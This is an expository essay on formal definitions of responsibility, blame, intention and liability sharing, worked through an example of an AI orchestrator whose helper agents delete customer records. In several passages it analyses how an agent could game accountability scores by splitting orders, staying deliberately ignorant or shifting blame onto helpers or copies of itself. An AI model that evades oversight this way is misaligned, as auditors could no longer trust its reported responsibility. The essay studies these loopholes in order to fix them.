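These scores are even more sensitive to the choice of variables than the yes-or-no verdicts were. Adding variables for whether all of the requests (E) or only some of them (P) were in the batch made each command a cause by itself. It also raises the first command's degree of responsibility from 1/10 to 1/2 under the modified formula, and to 1 under the original formula, which doesn't count holding P fixed.

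If the storage service handles the ten requests one at a time, the nine commands behind the failed requests have degree 0. The command to helper 1 has degree 1 under the original formula if we may hold the other nine requests at "failed" even when the folder is still there. Under the modified formula, we have to hold all nine fixed, which makes k = 10 and gives the command to helper 1 a degree of only 1/10, although it is the only command that did any damage.

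### Scores are not shares

Du and Chen state that the degrees "need not sum to one", because each is a degree of responsibility for the whole outcome. A degree of 1/2 therefore does not mean half of the responsibility. The scores in the table add up to anything from 2 to 10, and they can add up to less than 1 in the finer rock-throwing model, where Suzy may have 1/2 and Billy has 0.

Dividing each score by the total to get shares would make the orchestrator's share depend on the number of helpers. The orchestrator would bear half of the loss in the version with one helper and a tenth in the version with nine, although it gave the same order and the loss depended on it just as much in both. An orchestrator could then reduce its share by recruiting more helpers. Dividing a bill requires a rule designed for that, such as the Shapley value.

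Chockler and Halpern point out a related limit. A voter who decides an election 1–0 has degree 1, and so does each of the 100 voters who decide one 100–99, though most people would probably say that responsibility is more diffuse in the second election. Similarly, in the version with nine copies, each of the nine helpers has the same score as a helper that destroys the only copy by itself.

The formula also ignores the size of each contribution. Chockler and Halpern suggest giving each variable a weight. The degree of responsibility is then the weight of X divided by the sum of that weight and the smallest total weight of other variables that satisfies AC2. In their example, a porch that can bear only 999 pounds collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They say both people have degree 1/2. But neither load would have been enough alone, so the collapse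 depends on each of them, and both people have degree 1, with or without weights. The example works if the porch can bear only 99 pounds, because either load is then enough. The plain formula gives each person 1/2, and the weighted one gives them 9/10 and 1/10.

### Ten commands instead of one

If an orchestrator sends one order to ten helpers and the company loses records as a result, that order has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the loss. If it sends ten separate, redundant orders instead, no order has a degree above 1/10, even though the orchestrator's reasons, the helpers' actions and the lost records are the same. With a hundred redundant orders, the score would be 1/100. An agent penalized in proportion to this score would therefore have a reason to send redundant orders.

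This happens because the formula applies to events, not agents, as *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of how people explain things, points out. Each of the ten orders made little difference, given the other nine. The mistake is to use one order's score as the score of the agent that wrote all ten. Similarly, if someone stuffs a ballot box with eleven votes, each vote may score only one sixth, but we would hold the person more than one sixth responsible for the result.

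The simplest repair is to add a plan variable that stands for everything the orchestrator chose to do. Let G be 1 if the orchestrator goes ahead with its clean-up plan, and let each Dᵢ = G. If we set G to 0, no orders go out and the company keeps its records, so G has degree 1 however many orders the plan contains. The orders remain in the model below G, so an engineer can still use them to find out which one was badly worded.

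Under the original formula, adding the plan variable G raises each helper's degree of responsibility from 1/10 to 1/2. Each helper's deletion now depends on a single choice upstream, so we can isolate it by setting G to 0. The degree rises because we described the orchestrator better. Under the modified formula, it stays at 1/10, which is a good reason for an auditor who uses plan variables to prefer that formula.

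It also isn't always obvious what counts as one plan. If the orchestrator writes ten orders at once, a single variable is clearly right. But if it sends five orders, reads the results, and then decides to send five more, a single variable would wrongly combine two moments, which can lead to circular equations. If we use two plan variables and either batch was enough to lose the records, each decision has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, so the problem returns on a smaller scale.

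Alechina and colleagues have a formula that addresses this, although they designed it to find out who is responsible when a team's plan fails. An agent's degree of responsibility is the highest value of m/k over all the causes, where k is the same as before and m is the number of variables in the cause that the agent controls. In one of their examples, one contractor must do two jobs on a road and another must do one job in between. If neither is willing to do any job, the cause of the failure consists of three omissions. The contractor with one job has degree 1/3, and by the same formula the other has 2/3.

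For the ten separate commands, the cause contains ten variables and the orchestrator controls all of them, so the orchestrator's degree of responsibility is 10/10 = 1. Its degree is also 1 in the other three versions. If it sends two batches, the formula gives 2/2 = 1.

However, the m/k formula has its own problem when several agents are involved. Suppose a second orchestrator independently sends one command, which is also enough to lose the records. The cause then contains eleven commands, so the orchestrator that sent ten has degree 10/11 and the other has 1/11. With one plan variable for each orchestrator, both have degree 1/2. This seems more sensible, since either plan was enough, and the second orchestrator shouldn't be less responsible because the first sent extra commands.

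An agent's score can also be lower because of an order it would have sent but never needed to. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) describes an assassin who has two chances to poison a victim's water. He poisons it at the first chance, and the victim dies. If he would have done nothing at the second chance in any case, his degree of responsibility is 1. If his policy was to poison the water at the second chance unless it was already poisoned, the death depends on his first act only when we hold the second one at "doesn't poison". This makes k = 2, so his degree is 1/2. Similarly, an orchestrator that would have rephrased a blocked order and sent it again would have half the score of one that would have given up.

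The proposed repair leaves out the agent's own variables when counting what we hold fixed, which restores the determined assassin's degree to 1. The original formula also gives 1, because holding his second act at its actual value adds nothing to the count. A plan variable that stands for "get it done, and try again if necessary" also works.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also replace the single best cause with a weighted average over all causes and their contingencies, arguing that an agent involved in many causes has more power over the outcome. The choice of weights therefore matters. They tried four weightings on a card game in which two agents play as a team, where a single drawn game had 19 combinations of cause and contingency. As the weightings used more information about these combinations, most of the responsibility moved from one agent to the other.

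Du and Chen want their audit system to resist this kind of manipulation, and they prove that an agent can't change its score by splitting one command into several messages. But their proof covers only messages that are all needed together, such as "find the folder", "open it" and "delete what's inside", and not redundant messages. In their system, an agent's score is the highest that any of its messages gets, so an orchestrator that sends ten commands, any one of which is enough, scores 1/10. The system would also need to merge redundant commands by the same author.

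### Low scores as a sign of good backups

The same number can also be applied to a good outcome. Chockler and Halpern propose it as a measure of fault tolerance, meaning how many parts of a system can fail before the system does. The system can't work without a part that has degree 1. If a program must reach a certain condition at some point and does so in three different states, each state has degree 1/3, and the program still meets the requirement if the condition fails in any two of them.

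When all nine copies of the customer records are intact, the records are safe as long as one copy survives. The first copy would be critical only if the other eight were wiped, so k = 8 and each copy has degree of responsibility 1/9 for the records' safety. A well-backed-up system therefore has no highly responsible part, which is what its designer wants. If all nine helpers wipe their copies, each deletion has degree 1 for the loss, because the records would have survived without it.

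This calculation can also reveal a weakness before an accident. If all nine helpers would misread an order to delete old files, each copy still has degree 1/9 for the records' safety, but the absence of that order has degree 1, because a single command would destroy everything. The nine copies protect the company against broken disks but not against a misread order from its own orchestrator. A designer could reduce the degree of 1 by requiring a second agent's approval, though an agent built on the same model might approve the same mistake.

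Chockler and Halpern report that if many states of a program have a low degree of responsibility for meeting a requirement, either the requirement is incomplete or the program has redundant states. For example, the condition may have needed to hold three times, but the requirement omitted this.

### Should redundancy excuse anyone?

When the outcome is harmful, this feature looks like a defect. Suppose two companies share a storage folder, and each company's orchestrator independently orders the folder deleted. Either order would have been enough, so each orchestrator has degree 1/2. If a hundred companies had done the same, each orchestrator would have degree 1/100, although it would have had degree 1 for the same order if it had acted alone. A plan variable doesn't help here, because the hundred decisions are separate.

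Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American tort law often takes the opposite view, that a wrongdoer's responsibility doesn't shrink because someone else also caused the injury. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit Ned's $100 bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, each thrower has degree of responsibility 1/2. But if Billy is broke, the rule of joint and several liability lets Ned collect the full $100 from Suzy. If breaking the bottle takes both rocks, each thrower has degree 1, and it isn't clear that the law should treat that case differently.

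Chockler and Halpern's main answer is that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the score, because it measures how close an act came to being decisive. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler 2016) also presents it as a way to compare how critical different causes are. On this interpretation, a score of 1/100 describes the situation and doesn't make the act any more excusable. Chockler and Halpern add that they deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions, both of which matter for moral judgment. I find this answer convincing within its limits, but it greatly narrows what the score can be used for. A court that used the score to set damages would learn from it only how many other sufficient orders there were.

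Another answer is that the responsibility still belongs to the group. Under the modified definition, the hundred orders together are the cause. If we treat the hundred orchestrators as one party in Alechina and colleagues' formula, that party has degree 100/100. This fits joint and several liability quite well, since the rule lets the victim collect from any member and leaves the members to divide the cost among themselves.

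Du and Chen avoid the problem differently, by reporting whether an agent broke a rule separately from how much its act mattered. An orchestrator that skipped a required approval is in breach whether its score is 1 or 1/100. This works only if the people who receive the report keep the two findings separate. If an insurer multiplied the penalty for the breach by the score, a low score would again reduce the penalty.

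## Bringing in what the agent knew, could have done and aimed at

The degree of responsibility treats the accident as fully known. When the orchestrator gave its order, it didn't know whether the helper would misread it, and giving an order to a helper that misreads one order in a million seems less blameworthy than giving it to one that misreads half its orders. Blame also depends on whether the orchestrator had a safer way to free the disk space, and whether it aimed to delete the records. Formal definitions exist for all three factors, but each needs an input that the causal model's equations don't supply.

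### Degree of blame

An agent can be unsure of the facts, such as whether the helper will misread the order. It can also be unsure how the world works, such as whether the storage service keeps deleted folders for thirty days. Chockler and Halpern therefore represent an agent's uncertainty as a list of situations, each a model together with a context, and a probability for each situation. This is the agent's epistemic state. The degree of blame of an act for an outcome is then the expected degree of responsibility:

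degree of blame = the sum, over all the situations, of (probability of the situation) × (degree of responsibility of the act in it)

We consider the situations the agent thinks possible just before it acts. In each, we set the act directly, work out what follows, and calculate the degree of responsibility as before. A situation adds nothing if the outcome doesn't happen in it or had already happened before the act.

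Suppose Suzy thinks it equally likely that Billy has already broken the bottle, that his rock will hit at the same moment as hers, that hers will hit first, and that he won't throw. Under the original formula, her degrees of responsibility in these situations are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, so her degree of blame is 5/8. If we disallow the setting in which Billy throws and misses, her degree of blame is 1/2.

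Chockler and Halpern use a firing squad to distinguish blame from responsibility. Ten excellent marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle holds a live bullet and the others hold blanks, and no marksman knows who has the live bullet. The one who has it has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. But each of them thought there was a 1/10 chance that his own shot would kill, so each has degree of blame 1/10. A marksman's degree of blame equals the probability he gives to having the live bullet. If he has it but is certain that he doesn't, his responsibility is 1 and his blame is 0, and if he doesn't have it but is certain that he does, his responsibility is 0 and his blame is 1.

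In the storage example, suppose the orchestrator knows that each helper has a 5% chance of misreading its order, independently of the others. With one helper, the order's degree of responsibility is 1 if the helper misreads it and 0 otherwise, so its degree of blame is 0.05. If one command goes to ten helpers and any one deletion is enough to cause the outcome, the order's degree of responsibility is 1 whenever at least one helper misreads it, so its degree of blame is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40.

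With ten separate commands, if m helpers misread their orders, each of those m commands has degree of responsibility 1/m, by the same count as before, and the others have 0. These degrees add up to 1 whenever there is a loss, so the ten degrees of blame add up to the chance of a loss, 0.40. Since the commands are alike, each has degree of blame 0.04.

| Version | Blame of each command, independent misreadings | Blame of each command, if all helpers misread together |
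|---|---|---|
| One helper | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One command to ten helpers, any one enough | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Ten separate commands, any one enough | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| One command to nine helpers, all needed | 2 in a trillion | 0.05 |

In the version with nine copies of the records, an orchestrator that wrongly assumes independence will think itself almost blameless.

Splitting an order still lowers each command's degree of blame. With a hundred separate commands and independent misreadings, it falls to about 0.01, even though the chance of a loss rises to 99.4%. Adding the plan variable fixes this as before, because the plan's degree of blame is the chance that it leads to a loss.

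### Which beliefs count

In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a doctor treats a patient who has high blood pressure with a drug that is dangerous for people with that condition, and the patient dies. The treatment caused the death, with degree of responsibility 1. But the doctor had never heard of the side effect, so the drug doesn't kill the patient in any situation he considered possible, and his degree of blame is 0. A lawyer might argue that the medical literature documents the side effect well, so the doctor should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. Had he done both, he would have thought the drug likely to kill, and relative to those beliefs his degree of blame is quite high. Degree of blame can be computed from either set of beliefs, and Chockler and Halpern leave it to the lawyer to convince the court which to use.

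A judge could also use what the agent believes after the event. Suppose that, besides the 5% chance of a misreading, there was a 1% chance that a disk fault would destroy the records at the same moment. Before the order, the orchestrator's degree of blame is about 0.05. Once the records are gone, it can rule out the situations in which they survive, and its expected degree of responsibility rises to about 0.84, because a misreading is a much more likely explanation than a fault. The case where both happened counts half. The second number is useful to an engineer looking for the cause of the loss, but it is an unfair measure of how badly the orchestrator behaved, because the same careful order would score 0 if the records survived.

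Halpern suggests that the agent's actual beliefs are relevant to intent, and that what it should have believed may be more appropriate for judging liability. According to Hart and Honoré, whom Chockler and Halpern cite, different legal theories have treated all three sets of beliefs as relevant to responsibility.

The choice of beliefs matters for helpers too. The helper that misreads the folder believes it is deleting old files. Its degree of blame is therefore 0 when computed from its own beliefs, but close to 1 when computed from the beliefs it would have had after listing the folder's contents.

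### The reward for ignorance

Computing an agent's blame from its own beliefs gives it a reason not to find things out. Suppose the orchestrator assumes that any helper misreads one order in a thousand, but a log it could open in a second shows that this helper misreads one in twenty. If the orchestrator opens the log and gives the order anyway, its degree of blame is 0.05, compared with 0.001 if it gives the same, equally dangerous order without opening the log.

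One might reply that this orchestrator's beliefs were too optimistic, and that an agent with accurate beliefs wouldn't gain on average. Suppose nine helpers in ten never misread an order, one in ten misreads half of its orders, and a test would show which kind of helper the orchestrator has. Without the test, the orchestrator's degree of blame is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. With the test, it is 0.5 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, which also averages 0.05.

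But this assumes that somebody scores every order, and auditors usually calculate blame only after a loss. An orchestrator that skips the test loses the records with probability 0.05 and then scores 0.05, so its expected score is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. If it runs the test and gives the order whatever the result, its expected score is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, ten times as high. So an agent that intends to give the order regardless gets a lower expected score by not testing, however accurate its beliefs are.

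*Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (2025) takes up Peels's view that ignorance excuses an agent fully only if the agent believes the proposition is false or has never considered it. An agent that has considered the question and left it open is at least partly blameworthy. The degree of blame roughly matches this view, since an agent that gives a misreading no probability scores 0 and an undecided one scores above 0. Training AI agents on such a score would create the wrong incentive, because it would favor agents that never consider the possibility. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018) proposes a condition with a similar effect, that a group is blameworthy only if it had a way to prevent the outcome, knew that it had one, and knew what it was. An orchestrator that hasn't read the storage service's manual doesn't know that the service offers recoverable deletion, so it isn't blameworthy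 for failing to use it.

The obvious fix is to score the agent on what it should have known. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give the example of a driver who has drunk several bottles of beer and sincerely thinks an accident unlikely. Nobody would use his estimate. For a doctor who was too lazy to read a drug's warning, they would use the probabilities he would have had if he had read it. Their definition allows whichever probability distribution seems most appropriate to the judge.

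So the repair needs a rule about what an agent ought to find out, which lawyers call a standard of care. The degree of blame depends heavily on that rule. If the orchestrator should have read the helper's log, its degree of blame is 0.05. If it should have tried the clean-up on a copy of the disks first, its degree of blame is 1, because it would have seen this helper pick the wrong folder. The equations and probabilities don't determine which check it should have made. A trial run might be an obvious precaution for a folder that could hold customer records but a waste of money for a folder of thumbnails.

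Part of the standard can still be calculated. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), which deals with what a company knows, distinguishes wilful blindness, where a firm suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it, from a passive failure to inquire. Its evidence of wilful blindness is that the firm chose not to complete a procedure that needed few resources and would almost certainly have established the fact. By that test, not opening the log looks bad if the orchestrator had reason to suspect the helper, and skipping a trial run that needs many resources looks better. A company can also measure how often each helper misreads orders and use that rate instead of the orchestrator's own estimate. The orchestrator then gains nothing from ignorance on common tasks, but this doesn't help with rare tasks, where nobody has measured the rate.

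### What the alternatives would have cost

The degree of blame takes no account of what else the agent could have done. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, which they call the degree of blameworthiness, starts from a comparison. Take the act a, an alternative a′, and a bad outcome. Let δ be the probability of the outcome if the agent does a, minus its probability if the agent does a′, or 0 if that difference is negative. Then

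blameworthiness of a relative to a′ = δ × (N − extra cost of a′) / N

The extra cost is how much more a′ would cost than a, or 0 if it would cost less. N is a number larger than the cost of any available act, and the larger it is, the less the extra cost reduces blame. The degree of blameworthiness of a is the highest value over all the alternatives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner include costs to handle cases like one in which Bob could have saved Tom by giving up his own life, but did nothing. Bob's inaction raised the chance of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but most people wouldn't blame him.

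Suppose the orchestrator can hand the clean-up to ten helpers, with a 0.4 chance of losing the records. It can also do the work itself, with a 0.1 chance of losing them and an extra cost of 2 in time and computing. Or it can leave the disks full, which is safe but has an extra cost of 8. Let N = 10.

| Alternative to delegating | Rise in the chance of a loss | Cost factor | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
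| Doing the work itself | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Not doing the task | 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 | (10 − 8)/10 = 0.2 | 0.08 |

The degree of blameworthiness for delegating is therefore 0.24. On this calculation, the orchestrator is to blame mainly for not doing the work itself, and only slightly for not refusing a task that the company badly needed done.

That conclusion depends on N. With N = 100, the two values are 0.294 and 0.368, so the main complaint becomes that it didn't refuse. The switch comes at N = 26. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the discount somewhat subjective and expect N to vary with the situation.

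Blameworthiness also depends on the list of alternatives. If the orchestrator could have asked an employee to confirm the folder, with a 0.01 chance of a loss and an extra cost of 1, its blameworthiness rises to 0.39 × 0.9 = 0.35. Whoever draws up the list decides which precautions the orchestrator should have considered, so the result still depends on a standard of care. The costs come from the agent's own utility function, which assigns each possible world a number for how much the agent values it. An orchestrator that places an enormous value on finishing tasks will assign a high cost to every safer alternative, and if the judge sets N on the same scale, these bad priorities will greatly reduce its blameworthiness. An auditor should therefore use the company's costs, or the public's, instead of the agent's.

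This measure handles split commands better than the degree of blame does. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use one variable for the agent's action and allow its values to be whole strategies, so an orchestrator's action is the complete set of commands it sends. If we ignore costs, ten separate commands score 0.40 against doing nothing, the same as one command to all ten helpers. If the tenth command were judged alone, with the other nine already sent, it would score only 0.03, because it raises the chance of a loss from 0.37 to 0.40.

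The measure also applies to each outcome separately. Suppose six people will die if an agent does nothing, and pulling a lever would give one of them an 80% chance of living but wouldn't help the other five. An agent that doesn't pull it has blameworthiness 0.8 for that person's death (again ignoring costs) and 0 for the other five deaths. Similarly, an orchestrator isn't to blame for losing logs that an overnight purge would have deleted anyway, even if its order also lost the customer records.

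Many agents can each have a low score while the group has a high one, which is a problem of dividing group blame. For a single agent, the main practical difficulty is obtaining the probabilities and utilities. *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility* (Hammond and Belle, 2018) shows that a program can learn both from records of past decisions and then compute blameworthiness. To learn the utilities, the paper assumes that the probability that someone makes a decision is proportional to the decision's expected utility. This assumption is risky for agents, because a program trained on records of reckless orchestrators would learn that recklessness has high utility.

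### What the agent was aiming at

Blameworthiness doesn't distinguish an orchestrator that loses the records by accident from one that wants them gone. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add a test of intention: roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome.

Under their definition, an agent intends to affect a variable by doing a if some alternative act would become at least as good for the agent once the variable is fixed at the value a would give it. If the agent acted because of several variables, we fix them all together, but no more than we need. For example, suppose Louis plants a bomb that will kill both Rufus and Sibella. If he wants both dead, fixing Rufus's death alone wouldn't stop him, since he would still want to kill Sibella. Fixing both deaths would, so he intends both. If he cares only about killing Rufus, fixing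 that one death is enough, and Sibella's death is a side effect.

The agent then intends a particular value of the variable if it thinks that value possible and prefers it to the others. By this definition, a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation intended to affect whether the patient lived, but didn't intend the death.

The alternatives come from a reference set that the modeler chooses, and this choice can change what the agent counts as intending. Take the objective that gives an agent points for free disk space and a penalty if the agent itself deletes customer records. If an orchestrator orders a helper to clear the disks and the alternative is doing nothing, the orchestrator intends to free the space. If the alternative is clearing the disks itself, it intends to avoid the penalty, because the space would be freed either way.

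*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) adapts this for AI agents. It defines an agent as intending to cause an outcome with its act if another act would be just as good for the agent, were that other act also guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants but wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends their growth.

Ward and colleagues' full definition compares policies, which are rules for choosing acts, and fixes outcomes only in the circumstances where the agent's choice was meant to bring them about. This corrects two faults they find in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second step. In one example, a recommendation program gets a point whenever a user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app on, which is the best outcome for the program, although it can't affect whether this happens. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's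 definition implies that the program intends the user to watch only in those cases. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the opposite result, because it counts an outcome as intended only if the agent's choice affects it. They prove that whenever an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of the outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

Auditors can't easily inspect an AI system's model of the world, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral test of intention, which fixes the outcome in the environment and checks whether the agent changes what it does. In the video game CoinRun, one agent had always found the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end, so it hadn't intended to get the coin. OpenAI's GPT-4 told a user who suspected a heart attack to call for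 emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin instead, which suggests it had intended the user to get help.

An engineer could test the orchestrator in the same way by rerunning the clean-up with different information. She first tells it that the disks are already empty. If it no longer gives the order, its aim was to free up space. She then tells it instead that the customer records are already gone. If it still gives the order, it wasn't trying to lose them. If it doesn't, the result is ambiguous, as another of Ward and colleagues' tests shows. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user claimed to know already how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the word "C-4" made the model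 recognize the text or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. Telling an orchestrator that records are lost might similarly make it cautious about deleting anything.

None of these definitions is generally accepted, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls a consensus on a formal definition of intention an open problem. Ward and colleagues' proof that the behavioral and belief-based tests are equivalent assumes an agent that responds optimally to every change in its environment, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how far this describes language models.

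### Harms the orchestrator foresees but doesn't need

Suppose the only available helper is certain to delete the records folder along with the old files, and the orchestrator knows it. The orchestrator values the free space at 10 and the loss of the records at −4, so it gives the order, which is worth 6, rather than not giving it, which is worth 0. If the space were free anyway, not ordering would be worth 10, so the orchestrator would not give the order. It therefore intends to free the space. If the records were lost anyway, not ordering would be worth −4, so it would still give the order. It therefore doesn't intend to lose the records, although it knew they would be lost.

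Ward and colleagues likewise conclude that Bob doesn't intend to destroy Alice's car when he burns down his garage for the insurance money, although he knows that the fire will destroy it. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes a test from the legal philosopher Antony Duff, on which an agent intends the effects without which the agent would consider the act a failure. By this test, the loss of the records was not intended, because the clean-up would still have been a success if they had survived. Logicians of intention generally agree that people don't intend everything they foresee, and *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) treats it as a fault in a theory to imply that they do.

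The law also recognizes indirect intent. Direct intent covers what the agent wants, as an end or as a means, while indirect intent also covers the "almost certain side-effects" of what it wants. Someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends to murder the passengers. Ward and colleagues say that their definition captures only direct intent. So the orchestrator in this example has indirect but not direct intent to destroy the records. The difference could matter a good deal to a court that cares about a worker's purpose.

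Whether an agent directly intends an outcome can also depend on which variables the model has. Suppose the records take up most of the disk, so deleting their folder frees the space. If the model has one variable for deleting the folder and another for losing the records, the orchestrator intends the deletion but not the loss. If a single variable covers both, the orchestrator intends the loss too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same thing in a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless an agent diverts it onto a loop of track, where it hits a man. The agent intends the trolley to hit him, but intends his death only if the model doesn't separate the two. They think a single variable is appropriate if the agent can't imagine one event without the other. An orchestrator can easily imagine copying the folder before deleting it, which is a reason to use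 two variables.

Foreseeing a harm still counts toward blame, even when the agent did not intend it. The orchestrator's degree of blame in this example is 1 because it was certain of the loss. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition (costs aside), an agent who diverts the trolley in the ordinary version without the loop is also fully blameworthy for the one death, though nobody would say that he intended it. An auditor who looked only at intent would miss most of what is wrong with an orchestrator that treats the damage its helpers do as an acceptable side effect.

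*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' idea to designers, who intend an outcome if they structured the system in order to cause it. If a company sent risky deletions through helpers so that no penalty would reach the orchestrator, the company would have intended the orchestrator to escape the penalty, whatever the orchestrator itself intended.

### Beckers's revision

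*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) combines the causal and mental conditions in one definition. In its general scheme, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it had control over its act, the act caused the outcome, and the agent believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. Because the last condition refers to responsibility, a theory needs to define what avoiding it involves. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, whose account is Beckers's starting point, require the agent to minimize the probability of causing the outcome, while a definition Beckers builds from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's work requires the agent to minimize the probability of the outcome itself.

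Beckers rejects Braham and van Hees's condition with an example in which two assassins can set off a bomb. The second assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the first will turn on his switch, which would be enough to set it off. The second turns on his own switch, which makes the explosion certain. Given the wiring, his act causes the explosion only if the first assassin's switch is off, which has probability 0.4. If he had left his own switch off, he would have been a cause with probability 0.6, because whenever the first switch was on, one of the detonators would have worked because his was off. Turning on his switch therefore minimizes his chance of causing the explosion even though it guarantees that the bomb goes off, and Braham and van Hees would have to say he isn't responsible. An orchestrator scored on their condition could have the same reason to make a loss certain.

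The opposite defect appears when the outcome is certain whatever the agent does. Suppose every rifle in a firing squad holds a live bullet, and each member is sure that the others will shoot. No one's shot changes the probability of death, so nobody is responsible under the version based on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's work. Beckers finds this unacceptable. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defend a result of this kind with an election in which the army will install Smith if he loses. If that is certain, they think it reasonable that someone who votes for Smith has no blameworthiness for his winning. They add that such certainty is rarely justified. It may be justified more often among AI agents, because an orchestrator that knows the others are copies of itself with the same instructions can be nearly sure what they will do. If a hundred copies each order the deletion of a shared folder, and each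 expects the rest to do it anyway, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure gives each a score close to 0.

Beckers's own knowledge condition ranks the probability of the outcome above the probability that the agent causes it. An agent meets the condition if some alternative would have made the outcome less likely, or if some alternative would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it. The second assassin is responsible under the first clause, and the marksmen and the hundred orchestrators are responsible under the second.

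For the causal condition, Beckers replaces the modified Halpern–Pearl definition with the counterfactual NESS test, his own version of the lawyers' test. He gives two kinds of counterexample to the modified definition. In the first, the orchestrator again gives helper 2 a permission that it never uses, but helper 1 now deletes the records only if helper 2 doesn't. Under the modified definition, granting the permission is part of a cause of the loss, because the records would have survived if the orchestrator had withheld the permission and helper 2 had tried to delete them. Beckers thinks an unused permission can't be a cause, and it isn't one under the counterfactual NESS test.

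In the other case, from Rosenberg and Glymour, a gang leader orders his gang to join him in shooting someone, and they all fire at once. The modified definition makes the leader the only cause of the death, which Rosenberg and Glymour call morally intolerable. It would similarly clear the helpers if an orchestrator deleted the folder itself and ordered them to delete it too. However, this result depends on using one variable for both the leader's order and his shot. If we give each its own variable, the smallest set of shots whose removal saves the victim contains everyone's, so each gang member's shot is part of a cause again. This objection is therefore weaker than the one about the permission, at least for a careful modeler.

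Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility. It compares what the agent did with an alternative act. Of the acts that make the outcome least likely, the alternative is the one that makes the agent least likely to cause it. The degree is how much more likely the outcome was under the agent's act than under the alternative, plus α times how much more likely the agent was to cause it. A single orchestrator whose order makes a loss certain scores 1 + α, so the degree can exceed 1. If two orchestrators give equally destructive orders and each is sure of the other's, each scores α. The value of α therefore determines how responsible an agent is for joining in a harm that it couldn't prevent, and Beckers doesn't propose one.

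His definition deliberately leaves out several things. He assumes that an AI has control over its act whenever its program runs correctly. He treats responsibility as prior to blame, which would also have to account for costs and for how good or bad the outcome was. He also sets aside responsibility that comes from a role, like a captain's for everything that happens on the ship.

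## Dividing responsibility between an agent and its helpers

When nine helpers each wipe one of the nine copies of the customer records, the Chockler–Halpern scores for the order and the nine deletions add up to 10. That total is not a problem for an engineer who wants to know which changes would have saved the records, or for an auditor who reports on each party separately. But if several parties have to pay for a $110,000 loss, their payments must add up to $110,000, so each party needs a share of the total. Similarly, if a training scheme takes 100 points from a team of agents for every lost database, somebody has to decide how many points each agent loses.

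Under joint and several liability, courts need to divide responsibility into shares only when a wrongdoer who has paid tries to recover some of the money from the others. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) expect blameworthiness to count at that stage. They also discuss the philosopher Cooper's 1968 argument that a group's responsibility doesn't always divide among its members. Similarly, a stew's flavor depends on how its ingredients combine, and nobody can say what fraction comes from any one of them. Cooper may be right about some group harms, but his argument doesn't help divide damages.

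### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley published his rule in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation. It needs a number v(J) for every group J of parties, which measures how much of the total that group accounts for. We then imagine the parties joining one at a time, note how much v rises when each one joins, and average over all the orders in which they could join. As a formula, party i's share among n parties is

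the sum, over all groups J that don't include i, of [|J|! × (n − |J| − 1)! / n!] × (v(J with i) − v(J))

where |J| is the number of parties in J, and 4!, for example, means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The part in square brackets is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of J join before i.

In the storage example with one helper, let v be 1 for a group that is enough to lose the records and 0 for any other group. The orchestrator and the helper are enough together but not alone, so v rises from 0 to 1 when the second one joins. Each joins second in one of the two possible orders, so each has a share of 1/2, or $55,000.

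Nobody disputes the averaging. The disputes are about v.

Friedenberg and Halpern's measure of blameworthiness builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, which gives odd results for groups. In their example, 100 fishermen live by a lake, and the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that ten others will overfish anyway, so his own choice hardly changes the chance of the outcome. They all overfish and the fish die out, but each fisherman's blameworthiness is close to 0. A hundred orchestrators that each order the deletion of a shared folder, thinking it very likely that others will order it anyway, are in the same position.

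Their remedy is to score the group before its members. They ask how much the group could have lowered the chance of the outcome by coordinating, and what that would have cost:

group blameworthiness = (fall in the chance of the outcome) × (N − extra cost of coordinating) / N

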